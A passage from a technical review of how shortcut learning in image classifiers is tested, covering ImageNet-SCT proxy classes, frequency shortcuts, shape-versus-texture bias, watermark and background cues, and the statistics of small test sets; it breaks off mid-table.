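### Which classes score above average

Fishing vessels have a higher TPR than the network's average in five of the six networks, all except ResNet18 with AutoAugment. In the published figures, tabby cats have a below-average TPR in five of the six. The exception is the ResNet18 trained with SIN, where their TPR is 0.4914 and the average is 0.4871.

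That 0.4914 must be a misprint, because it would mean the network labelled 34.4 of the 70 cat pictures correctly. We can work out the right number from the false positives, since each wrongly labelled picture is a false positive for exactly one class. Multiplying each of this network's ten FPRs by the 630 pictures outside the class and adding the results gives 359 errors, which leaves 341 correct answers out of 700. The other nine classes account for 308 of them, so the network got 33 tabby cats right, a TPR of 0.4714. The published average also fits 341 correct answers. For the other five networks, the errors and correct answers add up to 700 without any correction.

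Tabby cats therefore score below average in all six networks. In the SIN-trained network the difference is tiny (0.4714 against an average of 0.4914), but this is the network in which Wang and colleagues had identified a shape shortcut for Siamese cats. If the kept shape raised the tabby score in any network, it should have done so in this one. This network did have the highest tabby score of the six, but it also had the highest average, as one would expect if training on pictures with replaced textures helps with renditions generally.

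Scoring above average is also easy, because the low scores for horses reduce every network's average. For the plain ResNet18, six of the ten classes are above average, including Labrador retriever and tree frog. If the average excludes horses, fishing vessels are above it in four networks instead of five.

Together, the six networks classified fire trucks best, with 62% correct, followed by cars with 59% and fishing vessels with 48%. Tabby cats came ninth with 32%, ahead of only horses. Fire trucks and cars are proxies for trailer truck and wagon, for which the researchers named no shortcut in any of the networks. They explain the high scores by saying that without a shortcut, the networks had to learn something more meaningful. That may be right, but it means a high score counts as false generalisation for fishing vessels and real generalisation for fire trucks, depending only on whether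 an earlier frequency search found a shortcut. Cars and fire trucks may instead have scored well because they are easy to draw recognisably or unusually close to their training classes.

### Counting the false positives

A network can raise its TPR for a class just by overusing the label. Subtracting the FPR corrects for this, and statisticians call the difference Youden's index. It is 0 if the network uses the label equally often for all kinds of pictures, 1 for a perfect classifier, and negative if the network gives the label to pictures of other things at a higher rate than to pictures of the right class.

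On the complete renditions, this correction helps the fishing vessels. The plain ResNet18 labelled 30 of the 70 vessels "container ship" and only 15 of the 630 other pictures. The vessels' TPR minus FPR is above the ten-class average in all six networks, so their good scores don't come from overuse of the label. Tabby cats are still below average in all six. Lorikeets look worse than before because the plain ResNet18 labelled 31 of them "humming bird" but also gave that label to 123 pictures of other things.

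The correction matters most for the renditions reduced to each class's dominant frequencies. On these, a proxy that keeps the cue should have a higher TPR than FPR. The next table shows this check next to the scores on complete pictures. The "lead" columns give the class's TPR minus the network's average, in percentage points.

| Network | Fishing vessel: lead | Fishing vessel, filtered: TPR / FPR | Tabby cat: lead | Tabby cat, filtered: TPR / FPR |
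|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | +6 | 0.21 / 0.34 | −10 | 0.13 / 0.06 |
| ResNet18 + AutoAugment | −2 | 0.04 / 0.08 | −2 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| ResNet18 + AugMix | +2 | 0.50 / 0.20 | −12 | 0.11 / 0.04 |
| ResNet18 + SIN | +16 | 0.04 / 0.11 | −2 | 0.93 / 0.74 |
| ResNet50 | +7 | 0.49 / 0.32 | −17 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| VGG16 | +10 | 0.46 / 0.41 | −12 | 0.26 / 0.20 |

The SIN-trained network labelled 65 of the 70 filtered tabby cats "Siamese cat" (0.93), but it also gave that label to 469 of the 630 other pictures (0.74). The 0.93 alone therefore doesn't show that tabby cats keep the Siamese cat's shape cue. The difference of 0.18 is more than chance would produce, so judging by this network's labels, the filtered tabby cats do resemble Siamese cats a little more than the other pictures do. On photographs, the difference for Siamese cats was 0.43.

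For fishing vessels, the difference is clearly positive only in the AugMix network (0.30) and ResNet50 (0.16). It is 0.05 in VGG16, which could easily be due to chance, and −0.13 in the plain ResNet18.

The fishing-vessel results considerably weaken the claim about kept cues. In the two networks where the vessels seem to keep the cue, they beat the average by only 2 and 7 points. Their largest lead, 16 points, is in the SIN-trained network, where the filtered vessels did worse than other filtered pictures. That network hadn't learned the shortcut, so something else must make fishing vessels easy for it, perhaps the general outline of a boat or the water.

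The 2023 masks can miss cues that have a backup, and the vessels may share such a cue with container ships. This is a possible defence of the claim, but if it is true, the filtered results can't support the claim either.

The plain ResNet18 labelled 2 of the horses "zebra" when given complete pictures, and 9 when 95% of the frequencies were removed. The filter is unlikely to have added stripes to the horses. The network had apparently become more likely to label any picture "zebra", since it also gave that label to 56 of the other 630 pictures, up from 12.

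Deleting only the container-ship frequencies from the renditions would test the fishing vessels more directly, but the 2023 paper doesn't include this test.

### The 2025 reanalysis

In their 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues used ImageNet-SCT again, this time with HFSS, which tests groups of frequencies instead of single ones. The table lists their ResNet50 results in order of the strength of the shortcut that HFSS found. The two middle columns give the TPR on filtered photographs of the training class, and the last gives the TPR on complete renditions of the proxy.

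| Training class and proxy | Photographs, 2023 mask | Photographs, HFSS mask | Proxy, complete renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, military aircraft | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Siamese cat, tabby cat | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Container ship, fishing vessel | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Zebra, horse | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Ox, Holstein | 0 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Golden retriever, Labrador retriever | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
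| Tailed frog, tree frog | 0 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Humming bird, lorikeet | 0 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Trailer truck, fire truck | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Wagon, car | 0 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

Under the 2025 rule, which counts a shortcut as strong if its filtered TPR is at least 0.6, the old masks reveal one strong shortcut in ResNet50, for container ship. HFSS reveals that one and four more, for airliner, Siamese cat, zebra and ox, as well as a weak shortcut for tailed frog, where the old masks showed none. The 2023 results had suggested that the larger network had mostly lost its zebra shortcut, but the HFSS result indicates that it still had one, which makes its low score on horses easier to attribute to the missing stripes. These TPRs are still reported without FPRs, so some of the five strong shortcuts may only be classes the network predicts by default.

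The argument from ImageNet-SCT also changed between 2023 and 2025. The classes that were supposed to benefit from a kept cue were first tabby cat and fishing vessel, then Holstein and fishing vessel. Wang and colleagues describe the scores of the 2025 pair as higher than or close to average. Holstein is just below average, with 26 correct pictures against 26.2. The 2025 argument leaves out tabby cat, although HFSS found a stronger shortcut for Siamese cat than for ox, and ResNet50 got only 14 of the 70 tabby cats right. Anyone who picks classes after seeing the scores can usually find one or two that are above or close to average.

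Across all ten classes, however, stronger shortcuts tended to go with lower scores. The proxies for military aircraft, tabby cat, Holstein and fishing vessel were not chosen to remove the strong shortcuts in their training classes. ResNet50 got 36% of those pictures right, compared with 45% in the five classes without a strong shortcut. The rank correlation between the strength of the HFSS shortcut and the score on the proxy is about −0.4 over all ten classes, but so few classes can easily produce such a figure by chance. Taken at face value, it agrees with the researchers' broader view that shortcuts impair generalisation, but it does not support the idea that kept cues inflate the scores.

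The 2025 paper also reports scores for the proxies under the HFSS masks, from which Wang and colleagues conclude that the weak shortcuts for tailed frog and golden retriever survive in the renditions. These scores are hard to believe. They include 0.70 for fire truck and 0.51 for car, yet with the same masks the network recognises only 8% of trailer-truck photographs and 6% of wagon photographs. A mask that hides nearly every trailer truck is unlikely to leave most fire trucks recognisable. The row averages 0.39, close to the 0.37 for complete renditions, so it may mistakenly contain scores for unfiltered pictures. Until someone reruns the test, the evidence that the renditions of tree frogs and Labradors keep a cue is weak.

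### How much seventy pictures can show

Even correct scores would be imprecise with so few pictures per class. A suitable measure is the *Wilson interval*, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed one. For a share p of n pictures, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The plain ResNet18 got 30 of the 70 fishing vessels right. The formula gives an interval of 0.32 to 0.55, which includes the network's average of 0.37. This is not enough evidence to conclude that fishing vessels are easier for this network than the typical class.

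The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but is unreliable when p is near zero. For 2 correct horses out of 70, it gives an interval that starts below zero, and for no correct horses it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson intervals for these two scores are about 0.01 to 0.10 and 0 to 0.05. Sampling error therefore can't explain the very low horse scores, but this doesn't establish that the missing stripes do.

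Working out the interval for fishing vessels and tabby cats in all six networks gives twelve comparisons with an average. Eight of the intervals include the network's average. The four that don't are fishing vessels in the SIN-trained network, which are above it, and tabby cats in ResNet50, VGG16 and the network with AugMix, which are below it. None of the four helps the claim about kept cues: the SIN-trained network had not learned the container-ship shortcut, and the tabby cats are on the wrong side. (The comparison is approximate, because the average is itself an estimate and includes the class in question.)

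Together, the six networks labelled fishing vessels correctly in 200 of 420 attempts. A calculation with n = 420 would give a margin of only about 5 points either way, but the real margin is wider because all six were trained on the same photographs and tested on the same 70 pictures. A few boat paintings that happen to be easy will raise all six scores at once.

The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The paper gives one score per network, and networks that differ only in their random starting values can rely on shape to very different degrees. A gap of two or three points between two columns of the table might disappear if the researchers retrained both networks.

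#### Choosing the number of pictures

A designer who wants to measure a cue gap needs to know how many pictures to collect. For two separate groups of n pictures, with true rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning that it will detect a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. For rates of 0.45 and 0.35, this is

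7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2275) / 0.01 ≈ 372

or about 375 pictures per group in round numbers. With 70 per group, the power is only about 23%, so a real ten-point gap would go undetected more than three times out of four. The smallest difference that 70 pictures per group can detect with 80% power is about 23 points.

So 70 is plenty to detect a large difference, such as a network recognising 70% of the horses in zebra-print rugs and 10% of the plain ones. But most of the argument about fishing vessels depends on small leads of 2 to 10 points, and 70 is too few to detect those.

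At the rate of Ritter and colleagues' search, collecting 375 pictures for each of two proxies in ten classes, or 7,500 in total, would take about 167 working days. Fewer pictures are enough if the question is about cues in general. With 70 pictures per proxy and a kept and a removed version of all ten classes, each group has 700 pictures, and the test can detect an average gap of about 7 points. However, it can't measure the gap in a single class precisely, and a large gap in one class could go unnoticed if the gaps in the others are small. ImageNet-SCT can't use this design because none of its classes has both versions.

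Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many pictures, so the designer should decide on the smallest gap that would matter before collecting pictures. A gap of 5 points would take about 1,500 pictures per group to detect, and it may be too small to matter for a claim that a benchmark is misleading.

### Six small networks, and little later use

The results come from networks that are small by current standards, trained from scratch on only ten classes. Wang and colleagues trained them for 200 passes through the photographs, which gave the networks plenty of opportunity to learn the photographs' peculiarities. They expect shortcut learning to be more severe with more classes, because a harder problem makes networks more likely to rely on a quick solution, but the ImageNet-SCT results don't test this conjecture.

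ImageNet-SCT has been public since 2023, but few researchers seem to have used it. The 2025 paper, from the same group, appears to be the only later one with results on it. Şirin and colleagues used eight other datasets in their 2026 study of frequency shortcuts.

The group also did not use ImageNet-SCT to test its proposed remedy. In *DFM-X*, Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) proposed a data augmentation that filters some training pictures with the dominant frequency map of a different class. For example, a picture of a truck keeps only the frequencies that matter most for ships, but its label is still "truck". The network can then no longer rely on those frequencies to identify ships.

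They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on copies of its test pictures with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. When the method filtered half of the training pictures, a ResNet18's accuracy on the distorted pictures rose from 77.5% to 81.4%, and its accuracy on clean ones stayed at 92.1%. AugMix alone did better on the distorted pictures, with 83.5%, and the two together reached 84.6%. These gains are useful, but they are only indirect evidence that the network relies less on shortcuts, because a blurred or foggy ship is still a photograph of a ship, and the distortions weren't designed to remove a particular shortcut.

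ImageNet-SCT would have suited networks trained on CIFAR-10 better than the networks it was built for. CIFAR-10's labels are aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, which correctly describe every test class except the Holsteins, or nine of the ten. A CIFAR-10 network could label a horse correctly, so nobody would have to decide whether "zebra" is a reasonable answer. The designer would still have to search for the cues that network relies on and mark which renditions keep them.

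## Keeping the class fixed and changing only the cue

Horses and zebras differ in more than stripes, so a low score on drawn horses is weak evidence about the effect of stripes. A more direct test uses the same class with and without the cue. The cue gap then comes closer to measuring the effect of the cue alone, though removing or swapping a cue nearly always changes something else in the picture.

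### A cat in an elephant's skin

The best-known design puts two cues in conflict within one picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, across 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and truck. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, a family that includes ResNets.) For most animals the texture was a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no such texture, so they used photographs of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly.

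They then used *style transfer*, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Each of the 16 × 16 pairings of a shape category with a texture category produced five pictures, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, shape and texture came from the same category, which left 1,200 with a real conflict. The measure is

shape bias = answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture)

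People had a shape bias of 96%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, 17% for VGG-16, 31% for GoogLeNet and 43% for AlexNet. A ResNet-50 trained on SIN, a copy of the training photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, reached 81%.

The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, so it does not measure accuracy. Suppose one network answers with the shape 240 times, with the texture 720 times and with something else 240 times. Another answers with the shape 30 times, with the texture 90 times and with something else 1,080 times. Both have a shape bias of 25%, although the second matches a cue in only 10% of its answers. This matters in practice because Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of their pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Reports of shape bias should therefore include the share of answers that matched either cue.

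In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to how the experiment was set up. One is that the texture pictures also contain colour and pieces of outline. A "texture" made of bottles, for example, is full of bottle shapes.

Another is that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the network's input contains far more texture than shape. A control experiment in the original paper gives some support for this. Geirhos and colleagues cut the textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker, as it was on Tartaglini and colleagues' white backgrounds.

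The last objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes of the objects, which may have nudged them towards shape. This is plausible, but Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the conflict experiment with written labels, so nobody knows how much the icons contributed. People still showed a substantial shape bias when the experimenters told them to ignore the shape and click on the texture.

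### Suppressing one cue at a time

Because a conflict shows only which cue a network prefers, Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is weakened and no rival cue takes its place. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories, and made four altered versions of each:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
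- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly spares edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people and a range of networks classified the pictures. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
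|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| MobileNetV3 (a small network) | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, not texture, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. Ranking two cues by how much a network needs them requires removing equal amounts of both, and by the paper's own measurements the amounts were very different. On scales where the original photograph scores 1, a bilateral filter with almost the same settings as the one in the experiment left 0.52 of the texture, but the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 0.18 of the shape. The basic ResNet-50 did well with about half of the texture and badly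 with about a fifth of the shape, so the results don't show which cue it needs more. Shuffling pieces about 37 pixels wide also breaks up any pattern coarser than that, such as a zebra's stripes in a close-up.

Comparisons within a column are safer, because people and networks saw the same altered pictures. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that even these comparisons have a weakness. Shuffling creates a grid of false edges, and some modern training methods blank out squares of the picture, so networks trained that way may simply have adapted to such edges during training.

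The same method gave different results for other kinds of images. Networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs lost much more accuracy when the filter weakened the texture, and most networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour. A test designer can't assume that the cues that matter for animals and vehicles also matter for other images.

### A watermark that means "carton"

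Adding a cue is often easier than removing one. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. None of the carton photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which most researchers use as the test set, has such a watermark. The team built ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark that repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" over every validation photograph.

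An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the cartons without the watermark, and its accuracy rose by 40 points with it. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so the cue gap is

44/50 − 24/50 = 88% − 48% = 40 points

The two sets contain the same 50 cartons, so differences in difficulty between photographs cancel out. This also makes the result more precise. For n pictures tested in both versions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

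1.96 × √((s − d²)/n)

where d is the gap and s is the share of pictures on which the network is right in one version and wrong in the other. At least 20 cartons changed from wrong to right. If none changed the other way, s is 0.4 and the margin is about 14 points either way. Two separate sets of 50 cartons with the same scores would have a margin of about 17 points.

Across the networks Li and colleagues tested, the gap for cartons averaged 27 points. Two versions of CLIP had a gap of 12 points, and the researchers found cartons with watermarks in LAION, the training data for one of them. Training a network to ignore texture evidently doesn't stop it from using writing, because the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, the method Geirhos and colleagues had used to raise shape bias, had the largest gap, at 52 points.

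On the other 999 classes, the watermark is a reversed cue. Over all classes, the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Li and colleagues treat this drop as a second measure of reliance on the watermark, but it also includes mistakes made because the overlay damages the picture. One version of CLIP lost 4.4 points of accuracy while its average probability for "carton" rose by only 0.01 points, so hardly any of its new mistakes can have been "carton". More likely, the writing hid part of the object. A useful control would be an overlay of the same size and contrast that doesn't look like writing. The accuracy lost with the control would measure the effect of covering the object, and only the additional loss with the watermark would be evidence that the network relies on it.

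### Two cues in one picture

Li and colleagues built a second dataset, UrbanCars, to study how a network behaves when two shortcuts are available. Each picture combines parts of existing photographs to show a car in the centre, another object to its right and a background. The network must classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck. In training, 95% of the urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a stop sign. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, in the same proportions. The two cues are independent within each class, so both match the car in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the training pictures, and neither does in 0.25%.

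The test pictures include every combination in equal numbers. Unusual backgrounds here belong to the other class, so the test reverses the cue rather than removing it. The paper reports how far accuracy falls below the average accuracy weighted by the training proportions. The table converts those figures back into accuracies, and the column where both cues match is calculated from the others.

| Training method | Both cues match | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
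|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| CutMix | 99% | 52% | 92% | 10% |
| Balanced by object (SUBG) | 96% | 33% | 96% | 31% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 97% | 95% | 94% | 91% |

With ordinary training, reversing the background lowers accuracy by 17 points and reversing the object lowers it by 13. Reversing both lowers it by 71 points, far more than the 30-point sum of the separate drops, because the network can no longer use one cue to compensate for the other. A designer who tests cues one at a time can therefore find only modest drops in a network that fails badly when both cues are misleading.

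#### When fixing one shortcut seems to worsen another

SUBG balances the training pictures so that a labelled cue, here the object, no longer predicts the class. This worked for the object, but accuracy with a reversed background fell from 82% to 33%. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another, also made the background gap much larger. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole and describe it as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut.

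Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a mathematical explanation for some of these cases. In an idealised linear model, each cue has a weight, and the network is right if this sum is positive:

weight of the true feature + weights of the shortcuts that match the class − weights of the shortcuts that don't

In an invented example, a network gives weights of 3 to the car, 4 to the background and 2 to the object. When only the background is reversed, the sum is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the network is right. If training then removes the network's use of the object, the sum becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the network is wrong. The weight of the background hasn't changed, but the network has lost a second shortcut that favored the correct class. When both cues are reversed, the same training raises the sum from −3 to −1, so removing a shortcut helps in the worst case or at least does no harm.

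The SUBG result fits this closely. After balancing, the network scored 33% with a reversed background and a matching object, and 31% with both reversed, so the object made almost no difference any more. The score with both reversed was also slightly higher than before. The wider background gap therefore needn't mean that the network uses the background more. With CutMix, by contrast, accuracy with both cues reversed fell from 28% to 10%. Those pictures had no helpful shortcut to lose, so this looks like a real increase in reliance on the background. The two cases look alike if a test reports only the separate gaps, but accuracy on pictures with both cues reversed distinguishes them.

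The evidence from ImageNet itself is weaker. Li and colleagues also compared methods that retrain only the last layer of a ResNet-50. With ordinary training, the gap for cartons was 30 points. CutMix and two other methods raised it to 32, which Li and colleagues count as a worsened shortcut, but with 50 cartons, two points is one photograph. Training on repainted pictures raised the gap to 36 points, a difference of three photographs.

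Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and uses another layer to weight them. Its scores on UrbanCars are nearly equal across the four columns. But its training pictures had their backgrounds and objects swapped in much the same way as the test pictures, so the scores give little evidence of how well the method handles cues that nobody anticipated.

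### Generated dogs and coloured digits

Pasted pictures have unnatural edges and lighting. *Spawrious* avoids this by using a text-to-image model to generate whole pictures of four dog breeds against six kinds of background, such as beach, jungle and snow. In the simpler versions, each breed appears mostly with one background in training and with a different breed's background in the test. In the harder versions, groups of breeds share groups of backgrounds in training, then swap them in the test.

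Generated pictures look more natural than pasted ones, but the designer has less control over them, because the prompt specifies only a few details, such as "corgi" and "snow". If the generator tends to produce dogs with thicker coats when the background is snow, or to show them from further away, those differences become part of the cue gap. Comparing the dogs' size, pose and colour across backgrounds would reveal the more obvious differences.

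*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) gives the test designer much more control. Its pictures show handwritten digits, and the software sets six properties separately: shape, texture, hue, lightness, position and size. The designer can make any one of them the label, correlate another with it in training and remove the correlation in the test. The designer can also add training pictures that break the correlation and count how many a network needs before it stops using the shortcut. This works very well for comparing how readily networks pick up different kinds of cue. But a network that relies on hue more than shape in digits may not do so in photographs of animals, where hue varies less neatly and shape is much harder to extract.

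### Animals in unusual places

The designs so far all use manufactured pictures. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) instead uses ordinary photographs. Its dataset, CounterAnimal, divides the photographs of each kind of animal into a group with a usual background and a group with an unusual one. For polar bears, the usual background is snow and the unusual one is grass. CLIP models did worse on the unusual backgrounds, and their accuracy fell more than that of networks trained on ImageNet.

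The comparison may be unfair to CLIP, much as ImageNet-A is unfair to ResNet-50, because the researchers chose backgrounds that lowered a CLIP model's accuracy.

Natural photographs contain no editing artefacts, but the two groups can differ in other ways. A polar bear on grass is probably in a zoo or on a summer coast. Its fur may be dirtier, and the photographer may have stood closer or further away. Fixing the class is a clear advantage over test proxies, but it doesn't control for these differences. A designer can reduce the problem by matching each photograph in one group with one in the other that shows the animal at a similar size and angle, but this means discarding many pictures.

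### Three tests of the same medical network

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) uses three tests, while many studies use one. In one experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They added an artificial mark to the training images of every patient with the condition and to none of the others. The mark was a small square in a fixed place, a square in a random place, or faint noise over the whole image. The squares imitate hospital tags and treatment devices, and the noise imitates the effects of different scanners.

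They then tested each network on images in which the mark was equally common in both classes, on images without the mark, and on X-rays from another hospital. The table reports the *AUC*, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column gives the difference in TPR between ill patients with the mark and ill patients without it in the first test, using a probability threshold of 0.5 for reporting the disease.

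| Mark in the training images | Mark equally common in both classes | Mark absent | Other hospital | Difference in TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Square, fixed place | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Square, random place | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Noise | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

The row for the square in a random place shows why one test isn't enough. On images without the square, the network's AUC was 0.05 below that of a network trained on clean images, and it did nearly as well at the other hospital. From those two results alone, a designer would conclude that the network was slightly weak. But when images of both classes had the square, its AUC was close to chance. The network had learned something about the disease, but it relied on the square whenever one was present.

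The difference in TPR, 0.99, is even more alarming. A TPR can't exceed 1, so the network detected at most about 1% of the ill patients who had no square. The AUC was 0.70 on the same kind of images, in the test without the mark. The AUC depends only on how the network ranks patients, so it doesn't show that nearly all of the ill ones fell below the threshold. A hospital could lower the threshold for images without squares, but only if it knew about the problem.

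The network in the noise row, by contrast, scored at chance on every test, so it seems to have learned nothing useful about the disease. The data from another hospital add a check for cues that nobody planted, such as those from a particular scanner. If the score falls on those data, the cause could be the equipment, the patients or the way doctors labelled the images.

Boland and colleagues also trained networks guided by a second network, which had been trained only on a small set of clean images. In the two experiments with squares on X-rays, the guided networks scored between 0.75 and 0.76 on all three tests. A network that has stopped using the mark should score about the same on all three.

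### The damage done by editing

The same study shows how large an editing artefact can be. For photographs of skin lesions, Boland and colleagues report that TPR differed by 0.41 between images with and without noise for a network that had never seen the noise in training. This network could not have learned the noise as a shortcut, so the noise must have affected its answers in some other way, perhaps by spoiling the fine texture of the skin. With squares, its TPR differed by only about 0.05. Without this network as a baseline, a designer would probably have taken the 0.41 gap as proof of a shortcut.

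A network trained without the cue is a good control, but training one isn't always possible. Alavi instead uses placebo edits, which apply the same operation as the real edit without changing the suspected cue. If the cue is an urban background, the placebo replaces one urban background with another, so both the real edit and the placebo have cut-out edges and mismatched lighting. For frequency filters, the placebo is a random mask.

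An edit can also change the object itself. An image editor used to remove a zebra's stripes may produce a convincing horse, and "zebra" is then the wrong label. If 5% of the edited pictures in a test have this fault, accuracy can shift by at most 5 points. The harm can be much worse in training. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single faulty edit among 1,000 training examples reduced accuracy on the hardest group to zero, though only with otherwise perfect data and no regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme weights). In either case, someone has to look at a sample of the edits, because an automatic check can make the same mistakes as the editor.

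### Do bias scores predict benchmark scores?

Shape bias is a single number that is easy to compute, and many researchers have tried to raise it in the hope of making networks more robust. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested this idea on 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, so differences in architecture could not affect the result. The table gives the rank correlation between shape bias and accuracy, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Adversarial training* uses images with small changes calculated to fool the network.

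| Benchmarks | All 48 networks | Adversarially trained | The others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Corrupted or unusually hard photographs | −0.53 | −0.91 | Not significant |
| Renditions, sketches and stylised photographs | Not significant | Not significant | 0.41 |
| Pictures changed to fool the network | 0.47 | Not significant | Not significant |

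Networks with a stronger shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs. Shape bias was only moderately related to performance on renditions, which ought to reward the use of shape, and only when adversarially trained networks were left out. Part of that relationship may come from how the images were made, since one of the three rendition benchmarks consists of photographs altered by style transfer, as do the conflict pictures used to measure shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that neither shape bias nor any of the other biases they measured can explain generalisation on its own.

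This rules out using shape bias as a substitute for testing accuracy, but it doesn't show that shape bias is a poor measure of what networks prefer. If a benchmark's pictures still contain a texture shortcut, a network that ignores texture should score lower because it doesn't use the shortcut. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that networks that could use high frequencies tended to do better on most benchmarks, and they similarly worry that frequency shortcuts in the data could be the reason. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the benchmarks are so different, but a picture can change a great deal in style and still keep a cue.

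### Pairs or proxies

| Design | What changes besides the cue | Realism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict pictures | The background, and some colour and outline | Low | Computing time |
| Suppressing one cue | Other cues to some extent, plus artefacts | Low | Very little |
| Added watermark | Part of the object is covered | Fairly high | Very little |
| Pasted pictures (UrbanCars) | Edges and lighting | Moderate | Cut-out objects and backgrounds |
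| Generated pictures | Whatever the generator varies | Fairly high | Computing time and checking |
| Natural pairs (CounterAnimal) | Pose, distance, season, place | High | Searching and sorting |
| Test proxies (ImageNet-SCT) | The species or type of object | High for renditions | Searching |

The pairs have the clearest advantage in control, and those made by editing also need fewer pictures. With separate groups, detecting a fall from 45% to 35% with 80% power took about 375 pictures each. If every picture appears in both versions, the margin formula above leads to

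n = 7.84 × (s − d²)/d²

If removing the cue changes the network's answers from right to wrong on 12% of the pictures and from wrong to right on 2%, then s is 0.14, d is 0.10 and n is about 100. The reduction in n depends on s, and it is smaller if the edit makes the network's answers change at random.

A proxy such as a horse is still useful for testing whether what the network learned about zebras carries over to a related animal, while a zebra with its stripes edited out tests whether the network can recognise a zebra without them. Some proxies are also easier to find than good edits are to make, because removing the stripes from an oil painting means inventing brushwork, and removing them from a plush toy means inventing fur.

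For a set of drawn zebras, the practical choice is probably to edit the drawings and include a placebo edit. An illustrator or image editor makes two copies of each drawing, one with the stripes painted out and the other, the placebo, with the stripes painted out and then back in. Suppose a network recognises 80% of the originals, 72% of the repainted zebras and 30% of the plain ones. The editing accounts for 8 points of the drop and the loss of the stripes for 42. Someone who compared only the originals with the plain zebras would attribute all 50 points to the stripes.

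## Dividing an existing benchmark by class and by image

Editing a hundred drawings of zebras takes a lot of work and tests only one class. A designer who already has a large benchmark can learn something about shortcuts without new images by dividing the benchmark into groups and comparing scores between them. The designer can group classes by whether a network has a shortcut for them, or group images by which networks classify them correctly.

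### Classes with and without a shortcut

Wang et al. (2025) divided the thousand ImageNet classes into a shortcut group and a non-shortcut group, separately for each of four networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, CCT and ViT-B). A class went into the shortcut group if the network's true positive rate (TPR) for that class on HFSS-filtered images exceeded a threshold. They then compared the two groups' average TPRs on unfiltered images from six test sets.

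| Test set | What it contains | Group with the higher TPR |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Held-back photographs | Shortcut |
| ImageNet-V2 | Freshly collected photographs | Shortcut |
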